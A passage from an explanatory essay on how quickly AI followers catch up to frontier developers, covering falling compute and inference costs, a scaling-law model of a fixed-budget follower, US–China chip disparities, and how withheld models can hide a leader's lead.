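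Two models from Alibaba's Qwen series fit this range. The newer one came seven and a half months after its predecessor and did better with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about 40-fold a year.

These rates measure catching up, which can be faster than progress at the frontier, because a follower can distil an existing model and already knows that the result is possible. If the follower uses a fixed fraction of the compute the leader used, then

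years to match the leader's old model = log(compute ratio) / log(yearly fall in compute needed).

| Yearly fall in compute needed | With a tenth of the compute | With a hundredth | With a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months | 20 months |
| 200 times | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |

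The first and last rows are the ends of the analyst's 80% interval for the true rate, whose central estimate is 20 times.

A critic objected that the results depended on a few models that used unusually large amounts of compute, particularly xAI's Grok 3. Without Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the weighted average fell to 44 times and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the results did not depend on these models, but still considered the method unreliable because the estimates for individual score levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year.

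The rates may also be too high. The method selects the models with the lowest compute estimates, and some of those estimates are low only by mistake. Developers may have trained newer models for the benchmarks, and the training figures leave out the extra computation that reasoning models use when they answer. The analyst and the critic still made similar forecasts for the year to September 2026. The analyst expected the compute needed for one particular score to fall 20-fold, and the critic expected it to fall about 13-fold.

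### The price of a fixed capability

Customers care more about the cost of running a model than the cost of training it. *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a 2026 study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, tracks the cost of the cheapest model that can reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. It depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens a model uses. OpenAI's o3 cost $0.30 per question on a set of doctoral-level science questions. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question.

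The cost of a given capability level falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. The average decline is 66% a quarter at first, which would be 75-fold over a year, and 32% a quarter two years later, or just under fivefold a year. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors arrive. If so, part of the early decline comes from lower profit margins rather than better technology. An earlier estimate supports this distinction. It found that prices for a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but that better methods accounted for only about threefold after allowing for competition and cheaper chips.

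Training for benchmarks also affects these figures. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that costs fell more slowly on tests with random elements, which are harder to prepare for. The statistical method can matter even more. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* fits three kinds of line to the same programming scores and gets halving times of 2.4, 1.4 and 1.0 months, or yearly cost declines by factors of about 31, 370 and 3,200.

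The leader may release the cheap model itself, as with GPT-5.6 Luna, so falling prices don't necessarily mean that followers are catching up. But falling prices do limit how long any capability stays expensive. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* says that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

### A follower with $1,000

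In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues calculate how long diminishing returns would take to bring a follower on a fixed budget close to the leader. They use the scaling law

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × compute^(−0.155).

Two developers start with $1,000 each, enough for 10²⁰ operations. Each has an unavoidable loss of 1.7 and an avoidable loss of 0.85. Each year, chips provide 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar and methods become 2.8 times as efficient, for both developers. The follower keeps spending $1,000, but the leader multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. The follower's effective compute therefore grows by a factor of about 4 each year, and the leader's by a factor of 14.

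| Year | Leader's spending | Follower's avoidable loss | Leader's avoidable loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $190 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The difference peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, because the leader has little avoidable loss left to remove. With an older scaling law, in which loss falls much more slowly with compute, the peak comes after about ten years. If methods improved tenfold a year instead of 2.8-fold, the peak would come after two years.

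No leader could keep increasing its spending at this rate for long, since the total would pass $100 trillion by year 20. But Gundlach and colleagues find that the difference in loss hardly changes if spending stops growing after five years.

People who only want to run a model catch up sooner. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a fixed budget per token pays for a model nine times as large each year. A model ten times as large corresponds to about 100 times the training compute, so the user can soon afford to run a model as large as the leader's best, and the difference disappears.

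The real data are mixed. Among models at a fixed price, the gap to the best score on the MMLU-Pro benchmark narrowed quickly. Among models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap stayed constant or grew.

### When small differences in error matter

The argument works only if a small difference in loss means a small difference in capability. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation, and the leader predicts it with near certainty while the follower guesses among ten digits. This raises the follower's average loss by only 0.0023, less than a tenth of the difference in year 15, even though only the leader can do arithmetic.

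Long tasks and contests also magnify small differences between systems. Gundlach and colleagues find that a leader keeps its advantage longer when a task requires several correct answers, and they accept that the gap might keep growing in competitive games.

In year 10, the follower's avoidable loss is seven times the leader's. If serious errors are proportional to avoidable loss, the leader can complete tasks about seven times as long as the follower can. Under this scaling law, even a leader whose customers need long tasks would gain only this sevenfold increase in task length from spending 340,000 times as much on training.

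But time horizons have grown much faster with effective compute than this law implies. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result applies to reinforcement learning and artificial training data, which can teach skills that human text doesn't contain.

### Unequal computing power

Developers' access to chips remains very unequal. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. In China, Huawei's data centre at Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the Horinger centre's capacity as equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and projects 141,000 by early 2028.

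Chinese companies can also rent or smuggle chips, but domestic production is unlikely to remove their disadvantage soon. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

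The computing power used to train leading models grows fivefold a year, and if methods improve tenfold a year, effective compute grows fiftyfold. A follower on the same path with equally good methods but a tenth of the compute would then be log(10)/log(50) years behind, or about seven months. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, which suggests that followers have roughly kept up with the leaders' methods. But the rate at which methods improve is uncertain, so the lag expected from unequal compute alone could be anywhere from 5 to 12 months.

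### What a short public lag can hide

The public lag at least partly reflects differences in training compute, which affect the scores of released models, but not differences in the compute available for running more copies of a model or more experiments.

A company's secret methods also stay hidden until it releases a model that uses them, which can take months. Cloutier and colleagues say that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for about three and a half months before it released a similar model to the public.

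During such a delay, the company can use its best model for its own research. Pilz and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a leader might run more and better automated researchers than its rivals and so increase its efficiency advantage. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains from using AI in research were noticeable at most, but expected them to grow within a few years. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the gains may already be substantial. The public lag would reflect them only once the leader released the improved models.

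Withholding a model also prevents followers from distilling it. Suppose a leader releases a model three and a half months after finishing it, and a follower then needs three months to collect the model's answers and train on them. The follower catches up three months after the release, but six and a half months after the leader finished the model. If the leader withheld its next model, the follower would have to make the same progress with its own methods and computing power, and a short lag in the past would be poor evidence that it could.
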